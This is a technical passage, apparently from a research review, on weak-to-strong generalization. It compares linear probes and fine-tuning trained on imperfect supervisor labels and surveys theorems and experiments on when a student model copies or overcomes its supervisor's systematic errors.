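With more labels, the difference in means gets closer to the direction derived above, so if that direction favours b, adding labels won't correct it. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly concludes, in a more general setting, that simple training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the correct answers.

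Logistic regression can get worse as the labels accumulate, because it looks for whatever predicts them best, and b predicts them perfectly. The covariance correction from the previous section, applied to the labelled classes instead of the true ones, gives a good idea of where it ends up. Take s_t = 2, s_b = 1, a = 0.8 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along each axis. Within a labelled class b never varies, so the variance along its axis is just the noise, 0.25. Truth does vary, because 20% of the items are in the wrong class, and that brings the variance along its axis to

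0.25 + 4a(1 − a) s_t² = 2.81

The correction divides each part of w by its variance, with these results:

| Probe | Weight on truth | Weight on the labeller's answer | Agreement with the weak labels | Correct where the labeller is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 1.2 | 1 | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| With covariance correction | 0.43 | 4 | 98% | 6% | 81% |

Both probes read the same activations and learned from the same labels, but the first nearly always gives the right answer, while the second is barely more accurate than the labeller. Making truth more salient wouldn't help the second probe, because the correction divides by a variance that also grows with s_t. A researcher who had only weak labels to test on would choose the second probe.

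With few labels, logistic regression may never get that far. If training starts from w = 0 and the labels are balanced, the first step points along the difference in means, and a penalty on the size of w holds the probe near that direction. Common software sums the loss over the items but keeps the penalty fixed, so the penalty matters less with each added label. As labels are added, accuracy can therefore rise at first, because random variation averages out, and fall later as w turns towards b.

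Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they fine-tuned whole models. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often began to drop well before the end of the first pass through the labels. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

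Logistic regression is sometimes the better choice. It gives little weight to a feature that is noisy in the activations, whereas the difference in means doesn't reduce a feature's weight for noise. Logistic regression also did better in the earlier example with statements about Europe.

### Experiments on the structure of errors

In 2023 Burns and colleagues tested the two extremes with linear probes. They took activations for SciQ from a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family and trained supervisors that could use only the first k numbers of each activation vector. The student, a logistic regression probe, could use all of them, so it could reproduce any of these supervisors exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled items and then labelled the other 13,000 for the student.

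The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors' labels far more often than those labels agreed with the truth, so they had learned many of the mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, which the researchers attributed to limited data and a light penalty on the size of w. The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped enough at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were clearly more accurate than those trained on the supervisors' labels.

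They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from the supervisor with 300 numbers. The student roughly matched that supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the algebra predicts. Deliberately adding noise therefore shouldn't cure systematic errors. When the researchers tried this in fine-tuning, it made the weak labels harder to imitate but didn't improve the final result.

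A supervisor built from the student's own activations is an extreme case. In the same paper, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled 40,000 pictures for linear probes on newer networks trained without class labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test pictures. A probe trained on its labels reached 60.7% on one network, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and 64.2% on a stronger network, against a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGRs were about 0.58 and 0.42, so the probe on the stronger network improved more on AlexNet's accuracy but recovered a smaller share of the gap to its ceiling.

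They also fine-tuned students on six sets of labels with the same number of errors. One set had a real weak model's mistakes, one had random flips, and two had errors on the longest or the shortest prompts. For the last two, they used a strong model trained on correct labels and flipped the labels of either the items on which it was least confident or those it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied enormously between the sets. Students quickly learned the errors on the longest prompts, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. When trained on the weak model's mistakes, they often improved for a while and then began to copy the mistakes. The result for long prompts may not carry over to probes, because fine-tuning can create the combination of length and truth that a probe would need to find already present in the model's activations.

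Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to which supervisor to use. Li and Cai prove a version of this for a linear student with several supervisors, showing that weighting the supervisors by their raw errors can be arbitrarily worse than considering only the errors the student can inherit. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses 12 pairs of open models and 15 language tasks to examine how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. Its explanation is that the two models have different knowledge, so a student gains less from a supervisor whose mistakes resemble its own.

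In their most drastic experiment, Burns and colleagues made the weak labels trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to every prompt in which the speaker gave the weak label as an opinion and asked what the model thought, so the student needed only to repeat a word from its input. Average PGR was 0.002, against about 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding a *confidence loss*, a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions even where they contradict the weak labels, had raised PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks. Here it raised PGR to only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, although it did help on several individual tasks.

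An opinion stated in the prompt is easier to read than a person's unspoken mistake, so these figures are probably close to the worst case. But open models do seem to represent such opinions strongly. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods for picking the right solution lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by under 5 points, and a change of tense by under 2. These methods used no labels for the task, or labels from an easier one, so the drop didn't come from copying a labeller. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor's view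 is the most salient of the three features, but they inferred this from the drops in accuracy and didn't measure salience separately.

More recently, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) tested systematic errors in image recognition in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They froze pretrained image models and trained only a final linear layer on a supervisor's labels, so their students were in effect linear probes. In one of their four datasets, 95% of the birds appear against the usual background for their kind, and a supervisor trained on such pictures learns to rely partly on the background. The students outperformed their supervisors on all four datasets when the pictures the supervisors labelled had the same imbalance as their training pictures, but the gain shrank when the labelled pictures were more balanced.

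The condition derived above suggests an explanation for this result, which is surprising because balanced data usually help. A supervisor misled by backgrounds is wrong mainly on the unusual pictures, so adding more of them lowers a, the accuracy of the weak labels, and truth has to be stronger to compensate. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, adding unusual pictures increased the gain. Liu and colleagues also retrained each student on the items about which it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the labels less harshly. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons without requiring information about which pictures are unusual.

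### Errors made by people

In nearly all these experiments, the mistakes come from small models or from the researchers themselves. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them, so s_t may grow faster with model size than s_b. With human mistakes, s_b could easily grow faster than s_t.

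Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) ran the closest experiment with people, in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They asked workers to write answers to instructions under time pressure and fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on the results. They expect the errors workers make in these conditions to be systematic, because faulty reasoning or social bias causes them. To repair the data, they had workers, still short of time, compare each human answer with one from the fine-tuned model. They put the preferred answer into the training set and trained the model again. This improved on the original human answers and worked better than using the same comparisons to train the model directly. So hurried people can correct some of their own mistakes if shown an alternative. However, the study didn't compare human errors with random ones at the same rate,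 and the task was writing text, where there is no single label to flip.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. It studies detectors that flag unsupported claims in a model's answers, corrupting 15% of their training labels in one of three ways. The first uses one randomly chosen annotator's labels wherever they differ from the final verdict, adding more annotators if needed to reach 15%. The second draws dissenting labels at random from all the annotators, and the third flips labels at random. A single annotator's dissent would probably harm a probe most, because one person's mistakes are more likely to share a cause that the activations represent.

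No study appears to have run the 2023 equal-accuracy test on a language model's activations using mistakes that people actually made. The test would need only questions with settled answers, one person's labels for them, and a second set of labels with the same number of errors placed at random. A researcher would train one probe on each set of labels, using the same activations, so that the probes differed only in the kind of error they learned from. If the probe trained on the person's labels did much worse on new questions, the activations would probably contain a direction that predicts that person's mistakes.

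## What theory requires of the strong model's features

The condition in the previous section came from activations with only two relevant features. Several groups have proved more general results about when a student outperforms its supervisor. In the three main results, the strong model's features stay fixed and the student learns only a linear function of them, so the student is in effect a linear probe.

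### A right-angled triangle

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student that predicts a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Let f be the student's prediction, g the supervisor's and t the truth. The distance between any two of them is their average squared difference on new items:

D(f, g) = average of (f(x) − g(x))²

D(g, t) is then the weak error, and D(f, t) is the student's error. D(f, g) is the *misfit*, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the labels it learned from.

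The theorem rests on three assumptions. The truth must be exactly a linear function of the strong features. The student must have unlimited weak labels, so that it finds the function with the smallest possible misfit. Finally, the set of functions it chooses from must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set also belongs to it. Linear functions meet this condition, because an average of two linear functions is linear. Under these assumptions,

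D(f, t) ≤ D(g, t) − D(f, g)

If the weak error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

This follows from geometry if we treat every possible prediction rule as a point and D as the squared distance between points. The linear functions of the strong features form a flat sheet. The truth lies on the sheet by assumption, while the weak labels usually lie off it. Training finds the student, which is the point on the sheet closest to the weak labels, so the line from the weak labels to the student meets the sheet at a right angle. The weak labels, the student and the truth therefore form a right triangle with the right angle at the student, and Pythagoras's theorem gives 0.30 = 0.12 + 0.18.

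If the convex set is a flat sheet, the student's error is exactly 0.18. If the set has edges, the angle at the student can be wider than 90 degrees, which makes the error smaller than 0.18. The angle can't be narrower than 90 degrees, because then a small step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the set, by convexity, and end closer to the weak labels. The student is already the point in the set closest to those labels, so no such step can exist.

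If the strong model's features can express all of the supervisor's mistakes, the student fits the weak labels exactly. The misfit is then zero, so the theorem guarantees no gain, and the error stays at 0.30.

Squared error suits a truth probe poorly, because the probe only has to get the sign right. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 and a random fifth of them are wrong. The weak supervisor's squared error is then 0.2 × 2² = 0.8. With unlimited labels, the student predicts 0.6 for true items and −0.6 for false ones, so its error is 0.16 even though it classifies every item correctly. Squared error can also fall without any gain in accuracy. Halving all of the supervisor's answers would reduce its error from 0.8 to 0.65 without changing how it classifies any item.

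Logistic regression minimizes a different loss, cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved a similar inequality for it, but only for an unusual kind of training. Their version measures misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probabilities:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

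Normal training uses the label as p and the student's output as q, but the inequality needs the reverse. In that order, the divergence is infinite if a label is exactly 0 or 1 and the student is any less certain, so the supervisor has to supply probabilities. Logistic regression probes also don't form a convex set, because the average of two probes' probabilities is usually something no single probe can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by training a mixture of probes, and with 100 of them the gain closely matched the misfit. The inequality is not guaranteed to hold for an ordinary logistic regression probe trained on yes-or-no labels.

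### When the truth is only roughly linear

Let ε be the error of the best linear function of the strong features, which is the lowest error the probe can reach. Charikar and colleagues show that their inequality still holds if they add a term proportional to √ε and other terms that shrink as the number of weak labels grows. Because of the square root, even a small ε can have a large effect.

An exact formula from Li and Cai shows where the trouble comes from. For a linear student with unlimited labels,

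gain = (supervisor's error that the student can't express) − ε

The misfit lumps these two quantities together. Some of it is error that the student was right to reject, and some is truth that the student's features couldn't express. A little algebra turns the formula into a worst case:

gain ≥ misfit − 2√(ε × misfit)

With a misfit of 0.12, an ε of 0.01 reduces the guaranteed gain from 0.12 to 0.05, and the student's error could be as high as 0.25. An ε of 0.03, a quarter of the misfit, leaves no guaranteed gain.

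Li and Cai also construct an example in which the same misfit can accompany a gain or a loss. It uses three independent coin flips u, z and v, each worth 1 or −1, and a student whose features can express u and z but not v. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v, so the student predicts 2u + z and the misfit is 1. If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor's label has the correct coefficient on v, and the student's error is larger than the supervisor's by 1. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the label has the wrong sign on v, and the student's error is smaller by 3. The items, the weak labels and the student are identical in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases.

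The experiments by Charikar and colleagues are consistent with this account. On artificial data, the gain was almost equal to the misfit. When they swapped the two models, so that the one with better features supervised the one with worse features, the loss, rather than the gain, was almost equal to the misfit. They also trained a linear layer on the features of MolBERT, a model of molecules, using labels from eight much smaller models. The gain again tracked the misfit, but the simple bound, without the extra terms, often failed. On one dataset of molecular properties, all eight students had a larger error than the bound allowed. On another, the bound was negative for four of the eight, though a squared error cannot be negative.

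Ranking the students by this bound still identified the best one on two of the three molecular datasets. But the bound includes the weak error, and measuring that requires correct labels.

### Learning from nearly random labels

Unlimited labels are a strong assumption, because a probe often has so few training items that it can fit every weak label exactly, including the mistakes. Wu and Sahai (2025) proved in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that a student that fits its labels this way can still succeed, even if its supervisor is barely more accurate than a coin flip.

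In their model, the features are independent Gaussian variables. A few have a large variance and most have a small one, and the correct label is the sign of a single large-variance feature. The supervisor uses some or all of the same features, but in its version the variance of the important ones stands out less from the rest.

Every size in the theoretical model is a power of n, the number of correct labels that the supervisor learns from. With n = 1,000, for example, the student and the supervisor might each have a million features. About 32 of these features have a variance of around 180 in the student but only about 16 in the supervisor. The student's other features have a variance of about 1. The supervisor then labels about 4,000 new items for the student.

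Both models have more features than labels, so many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and each model uses the shortest one. As n grows and the other sizes grow in these proportions, the supervisor's accuracy on new items tends to 50%. The student's accuracy tends to 100% if there are enough weak labels, and to 50% if there are too few. A threshold in the number of weak labels separates these two phases of the theorem.

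The proof splits the student's score on a new item into signal and noise:

score = S · x* + C · noise

Here x* is the feature that decides the correct label, and the noise is an independent Gaussian number with a variance of 1. Wu and Sahai call S the *survival* of the signal and C its *contamination*. The student's accuracy is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan(S / C)

This is 75% when S equals C and about 97% when S is ten times as large.

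S can exceed C because the supervisor's mistakes are spread thinly over many features. Most of the supervisor's weight is on a vast number of low-variance features, and its labels depend only slightly on x*. With 4,000 labels and a million features, the student can't recover all those weights. It fits the mistakes with tiny weights scattered over the low-variance features, and their effects largely cancel on new items. But the slight dependence on x* is common to all the labels, and x* has a large variance in the student, so the shortest weight vector relies on it more heavily. As the number of labels increases, S grows faster than C. Statisticians call this kind of harmless fit to wrong labels *benign overfitting*.

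This doesn't contradict the triangle argument. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating its supervisor once the weak labels greatly outnumber the features. In the limit, the misfit is zero and there is no gain. They also expect imitation with fewer labels if the supervisor's mistakes follow features of intermediate variance in the strong model, but they haven't proved it.

The weak labels help the student learn in this model. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, can't find the important features from the unlabelled items, because those features are too few and stand out too little among a million others. In some versions of the model, the student fails when trained directly on the n correct labels but succeeds when trained on a larger number of nearly random labels.

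The jump in accuracy from 50% to 100% depends on the correct label following one high-variance direction exactly. Wu and Sahai argue that if the label depended on a mixture of directions, accuracy would move between two intermediate levels. Even with a single direction, accuracy changed gradually in their simulations, which used n = 50 and between 50 and about 160 weak labels. At these sizes, a classifier based on class averages, much like the difference-in-means probe, did considerably better than one that fitted every label.

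### Which mistakes reach the student

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the features of both models to work out which of the supervisor's mistakes the student will repeat. They divide each model's features into two parts. In the principal part, patterns in a sample of items closely match those in the whole population. The remainder behaves like noise. A model can use it to fit individual training labels, but it hardly affects predictions on new items.

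For a sample of n items, let K be the table of inner products between the items' principal features, divided by n. The matrix

P = K (K + βI)⁻¹

takes a list of n labels and returns the part that the model can express with its principal features, slightly shrunk. I is the identity matrix, and β measures how strongly training penalizes large weights. Let P_w be this matrix for the supervisor and P_s the one for the student, and let y be the list of correct labels. The supervisor learns from correct labels on a separate sample. Xue and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same student trained on correct labels is approximately

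‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

The term (I − P_w) y is the part of the truth that the weak features miss, and it gives the supervisor's error. Multiplying by P_s keeps the part of this error that the strong features can represent, which is the part the student repeats.

A direction in the student's features is only useful if the labels carry information about it. Here the labels leave out part of the truth that those features cover, so the student repeats mistakes about it.

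Xue and colleagues illustrate this with one useful feature per model. The correct label y is a Gaussian number with a variance of 1. The student's feature is y itself, while the supervisor's is a mixture of y and an unrelated number ζ, also with a variance of 1:

supervisor's feature = √0.6 · y + √0.4 · ζ

Both models also have a very large number of noise features. The supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from understating y by 0.4y and 0.24 comes from adding 0.49ζ. The student uses its noise features to fit each of the supervisor's labels almost perfectly, but on new items its prediction is close to 0.6y and its error is 0.16. The misfit on new items is 0.24, as the triangle requires, even though the misfit on the training items is almost zero.

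If only the sign matters, the student in this example is always right, while the supervisor is right about 78% of the time. But if ζ were also a prominent feature of the strong model, the student would learn 0.6y + 0.49ζ, and its error would be 0.40, the same as the supervisor's. A model with richer features can therefore be a worse student if those features include the source of the supervisor's mistakes.

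*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) is a related analysis of networks with random features.

In that setting, stopping the student's training early can suppress the noise in the supervisor's predictions. But if part of the truth is beyond the supervisor's capacity, no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor.

The formula of Xue and colleagues depends on the correct labels y. To avoid needing labels, they use the largest factor by which P_s (I − P_w) can stretch any list of labels. This number measures the overlap between what the weak features miss and what the strong features cover, and it requires only unlabelled items and the two models' features.

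Xue and colleagues tested the measure in three experiments, each of which kept the student fixed and changed the supervisor. In the first, 150 small transformers supervised MolBERT. The other two used five text datasets. In the second experiment, 22 embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, supervised a linear classifier on the features of a stronger embedding model, NV-Embed-v2. In the third, 28 language models supervised the full fine-tuning of Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. In all three experiments, supervisors with a smaller overlap tended to produce students with a lower error. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the overlap predicted the student's error well, while the size of the supervisor's activations predicted it poorly.

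The theorem covers only fixed features, so it doesn't apply to the fine-tuning result. The measure also has two adjustable settings, which determine which features count as principal and how strong the regularization is. Tuning them against the students' errors would require correct labels. More fundamentally, the measure can't be computed for a human supervisor, because nobody can extract a person's features.

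Xue and colleagues' result also doesn't conflict with Li and Cai's coin-flip example. It relies on the assumption that the supervisor learned from correct labels by a known procedure, which rules out many possible truths, and their measure gives only an upper limit on the damage.

### Linear encoding and imitable errors

The three results depend on linear encoding to different degrees. Charikar and colleagues assume that the truth is linear, or nearly linear, in the strong model's features. Wu and Sahai also assume that it lies along one of the directions with the highest variance. The formula of Xue and colleagues compares the student with its own ceiling, so it can hold even if the truth isn't linear, but the ceiling will then be low.

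None of these results shows that the truth must be linear for a student to beat its supervisor. Under Li and Cai's formula, the student does better whenever the error it filters out is larger than the part of the truth it can't express. If the truth is only roughly linear, the student may therefore improve on a poor supervisor but not on a good one.

All three also take the strong model's features as given, a limitation that *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) points out in much of the earlier theory. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces useful features to pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) instead analyses a small network that learns its own features from weak labels. With plenty of data, the network could reach almost no error on new items while still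 disagreeing with many of the labels. In experiments, however, most of this advantage disappeared when training continued until the network fitted every label.

The results differ most on errors the student can imitate. In the theorem of Charikar and colleagues, the student has unlimited labels and copies all of these errors. Wu and Sahai's student avoids copying them because it has too few labels to learn a pattern spread over so many faint features. The division into principal features and remainder explains both outcomes. It also agrees with the two-feature derivation, in which an error did more harm the more strongly it appeared in the activations.

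The supervisor in Wu and Sahai's model makes mistakes because it was trained on too few examples, and those mistakes share no pattern. A popular misconception is more like a prominent ζ, so a probe that averages out a person's careless mistakes may still reproduce the misconception.

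## Choosing between a probe and fine-tuning

The main theorems in the previous section assume that the strong model's features stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes those features, so it can recover answers that the original activations don't encode linearly. It can also create a new direction that predicts the supervisor's mistakes. Even so, on the language tasks researchers have tried, fine-tuning has usually produced more accurate students than probes trained on the same weak labels.

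### What a probe on the original model misses

In 2023 Burns and colleagues compared five ways of training on some of their language tasks. They trained a probe on weak labels and another on correct labels, and did the same with fine-tuning. For the fifth, they fine-tuned a model on weak labels, froze it, and then trained a probe on its activations with correct labels. The three methods that used correct labels had these average accuracies:

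| Method | Labels for fine-tuning | Labels for the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the original model | None | Correct | 72% |
| Fine-tuning, then a probe | Weak | Correct | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | Correct | None | 82% |

The first probe trails fine-tuning by ten points even though both learned from correct labels, so label errors can't explain the gap. The final layer of the original model didn't encode the answers in a fully linear way. Burns and colleagues probed only that layer, so a probe on a middle layer might have done better. Some of the gap may also reflect what the model learned during fine-tuning rather than what it already knew. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found signs that fine-tuning builds new circuits for some simple algorithmic tasks.

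Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the other two methods. Although the labels contained many mistakes, training on them changed the activations so that a linear boundary separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

The final probe reached 78% because it was trained on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels alone scored noticeably lower. The fine-tuned models also end in a linear classifier, which Burns and colleagues put in place of the layer that predicts the next token, so both scores come from linear readings of the same activations. A better direction was therefore available after fine-tuning, but training on the weak labels didn't find it.

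### Fine-tuning first to make the answer more linear

Based on this result, Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels to make the model represent the right answer more linearly, then using a probe-based method to find it. They drew on earlier studies of image models, in which networks trained on biased data gave biased answers but still encoded the intended concept well enough for a new final layer to recover it.

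More recent work is less encouraging for weak supervision. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained a network, replaced its final linear layer with one fitted on examples held back from training, and measured accuracy on the worst-classified group. One of their four datasets, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, shows most birds against their usual background, so that group might be waterbirds on land. The new layer greatly improved accuracy on the worst-classified group when the held-back examples were better balanced than the training data, but did not improve it when they had the same imbalance.

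If the same holds for weak labels, a second probe trained on them would be unlikely to find a better direction than the fine-tuned model's own classifier, because the labels still contain the same mistakes. Nobody can balance the data without knowing which labels are wrong. One method that Hill and colleagues examine doesn't require this knowledge. It gives more weight to examples that the first network misclassifies, since these often come from the rare groups. With weak labels, it would give the most weight to items where the student's prediction differs from the supervisor's label, and those are the most likely to be mislabelled.

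The second step could still succeed if it used the labels differently, such as with a difference-in-means probe instead of logistic regression. That depends on whether fine-tuning strengthens the model's representation of truth more than it strengthens the features behind the supervisor's mistakes. We can't tell from the 78%, because a probe trained on correct labels can ignore those features however strong they become.

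Training can also make a task more salient without any labels. For the comparisons of chatbot replies, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which reply people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10–20%, even when measured against a ceiling that had the same extra training. This step can't teach the student the supervisor's mistakes, because it doesn't use the supervisor's answers. But some of the replies came from people or from stronger models, so the text may have helped the student in ways a real weak supervisor couldn't.

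Burns and colleagues also tried the opposite order, training a probe first and then fine-tuning every layer from that starting point, which is meant to protect what the model learned in pretraining. This did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because their ordinary fine-tuning already had a sensible start, with the classifier initialized from the weights the model used to predict the tokens "0" and "1". LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and allows only a simple, low-rank change to each layer, didn't improve results either. Burns and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and didn't tune the methods carefully.

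Awano and Suzuki explain theoretically how fine-tuning could make a concept easier to read. Their student is a small network whose neurons start out pointing in random directions within an s-dimensional subspace. Pretraining has already identified this subspace as relevant to the task, but not the one direction within it that determines the correct score. The score is symmetric about zero along that direction, so no linear probe on the inputs could detect it. They prove that training on the supervisor's outputs turns a fixed share of the neurons towards the right direction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training steps grows as s^(3/2), regardless of the input dimension. The outputs of those neurons then carry the answer in a form the next layer can use.

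However, the supervisor in this theorem already has almost exactly the right direction, and its error limits how close the student can get to that direction. The theorem therefore explains how weak labels can elicit a concept, but not how a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

### Both methods on weak labels

When Burns and colleagues used probes as both supervisor and student, accuracy was lower than with fine-tuning, but the experiments were much faster. They therefore used probes to try out ideas, and this was how they first saw their confidence loss work. *Bootstrapping*, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one and so on up to the largest, also looked promising with probes. When they fine-tuned whole models, however, it helped considerably on chess puzzles, only slightly on the language tasks, and not at all on the chatbot comparisons.

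A probe alone can be enough to beat its supervisor. In the image experiment, probes on stronger networks outperformed AlexNet, even though they were trained on AlexNet's labels. The experiment didn't compare these probes with fine-tuning the stronger networks.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared the two methods on open models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It fine-tuned the student with LoRA and tested on 25 language datasets, then set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. The fine-tuned student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21.

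The probes read layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers. One was a logistic regression. The other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the 50 training items whose activations are closest to those of a new item and goes by their weak labels. EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- **Prediction:** the probe answered the test questions itself.
- **Filtering:** the researchers dropped the 10% of training items on which the probe disagreed most with the weak labels, and fine-tuned the student on the rest.
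- **Relabelling:** they fine-tuned the student on the probe's answers instead of the supervisor's.

All three probes mostly did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels. They beat the fine-tuned student on a few datasets but did badly on many others, and some PGRs were so low that EleutherAI left them off its graph. Changing the layer or other settings gave no clear improvement, although middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones. EleutherAI also tried relabelling the data with the fine-tuned student's own answers and training a fresh copy on them, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.

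A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't need a flat boundary, so non-linear encoding can't be the only reason the probes fell short. But it treats every direction in the activations alike, so features unrelated to the task can determine which items count as close. Filtering removes random mistakes and difficult items but keeps the systematic errors, which matter most, because a probe that has learned such an error agrees with the labels that contain it.

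EleutherAI's results probably make probes look worse at coping with label errors than they are, because the ceiling in its PGR is the score of a fine-tuned model. Suppose that a supervisor scores 62, and take the ceilings from Burns and colleagues, 72 for a probe and 82 for fine-tuning. A probe that overcame every label error would score 72. Its PGR would be 1 against its own ceiling but only 0.5 against the fine-tuned one:

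(72 − 62) / (82 − 62) = 0.5

If the supervisor had scored 75, even a probe trained on correct labels would have scored lower. The fine-tuned ceiling is still the right comparison for a researcher who only wants the most accurate answers.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one pair of models and the failure of a few alternatives.

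Probes have done better than fine-tuning when the test questions differ from the training questions. Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA models, using correct labels, to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on other kinds of instruction. On the 15 hardest combinations of training and test instructions, a method based on the difference in mean activations was more accurate on average than LoRA fine-tuning. When the training and test instructions were of the same kind, LoRA was the best of seven methods on 81% of the datasets, and the difference-in-means method was best on 13%. Even the better methods were close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 hardest combinations.

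### Linear encoding over the course of pretraining

If weak supervision works better when the answer is more linear, a model should become a better student as pretraining makes the answer more linear. Yao and colleagues tested this on 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, which are copies of each model saved at intervals during pretraining. The task was to tell which of two chatbot replies people or an AI system had preferred, with one dataset for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Models with about a billion parameters supplied the weak labels. The student was a linear classifier on top of a frozen checkpoint, trained for one pass through 4,000 examples.

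For roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student was no more accurate than its supervisor. Its accuracy then rose and levelled off, though it fluctuated between checkpoints. Yao and colleagues separately trained probes on the final layer of each checkpoint using correct labels, and the probes' accuracy followed a similar course.

For the first 50 checkpoints, they calculated R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line relationship with another quantity accounts for. They did this for probe accuracy and, as a control, for the evaluation loss, which measures how well a checkpoint predicts text:

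| Model | Dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-7B | Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo-7B | Helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases, and the two predictors were about equal in the fourth. Probe accuracy and student accuracy were much less closely related for OLMo. On harmlessness, the rank correlation between them across OLMo's checkpoints was only 0.39.

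These figures don't show that linear separability is sufficient. The student was a linear classifier on frozen activations, so the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels is roughly the highest accuracy the student could reach. When that limit rises, the student will usually improve, whatever the quality of its labels. Many other things also improve early in pretraining, and any of them would correlate with student accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints.

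More importantly, the supervisor stayed the same within each series of checkpoints. To show that separability is sufficient, a study would have to hold separability fixed and vary the mistakes in the labels. In the earlier two-feature example, truth was almost perfectly separable, yet the covariance-corrected probe repeated nearly all of the labeller's mistakes.

Yao and colleagues also prove a theorem about why pretraining matters. The student has to learn a unit vector w, and the correct label is a non-linear function of the input's position along the truth direction v*. In high dimensions, a random starting w is almost perpendicular to v*. For the difficult functions they consider, a student that starts there learns essentially nothing from a number of labels proportional to the number of dimensions, even if every label is correct. They model pretraining as finding the direction of greatest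 variance in the inputs, which can put the student close enough to v* for training to work.

Near v*, the average gradient g of the loss on the weak labels satisfies

g · (w − v*) ≥ μ |w − v*|² − φ |w − v*|

Here μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth, and φ is the most that the supervisor's mistakes can distort the gradient. The pull is always stronger than the distortion when the student is further than φ/μ from v*, but the supervisor's bias can cancel the pull at shorter distances. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on the student's expected squared distance from v*. This bound shrinks during training, but only towards 2φ²/μ² plus a term that depends on the step size.

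More labels don't lower that floor, and the theorem doesn't always guarantee that the student improves on the supervisor. If the supervisor's direction lies in the region where the inequality holds, a student that copied it would fit the weak labels perfectly and g would be zero. The inequality then implies that the supervisor is within φ/μ of the truth, which is closer than the theorem guarantees for the student. The theorem can therefore guarantee a gain only when the supervisor's direction lies outside that region. In simulations, students that started well aligned with v* quickly overtook their supervisor, but slowly fell back towards its level when training continued.

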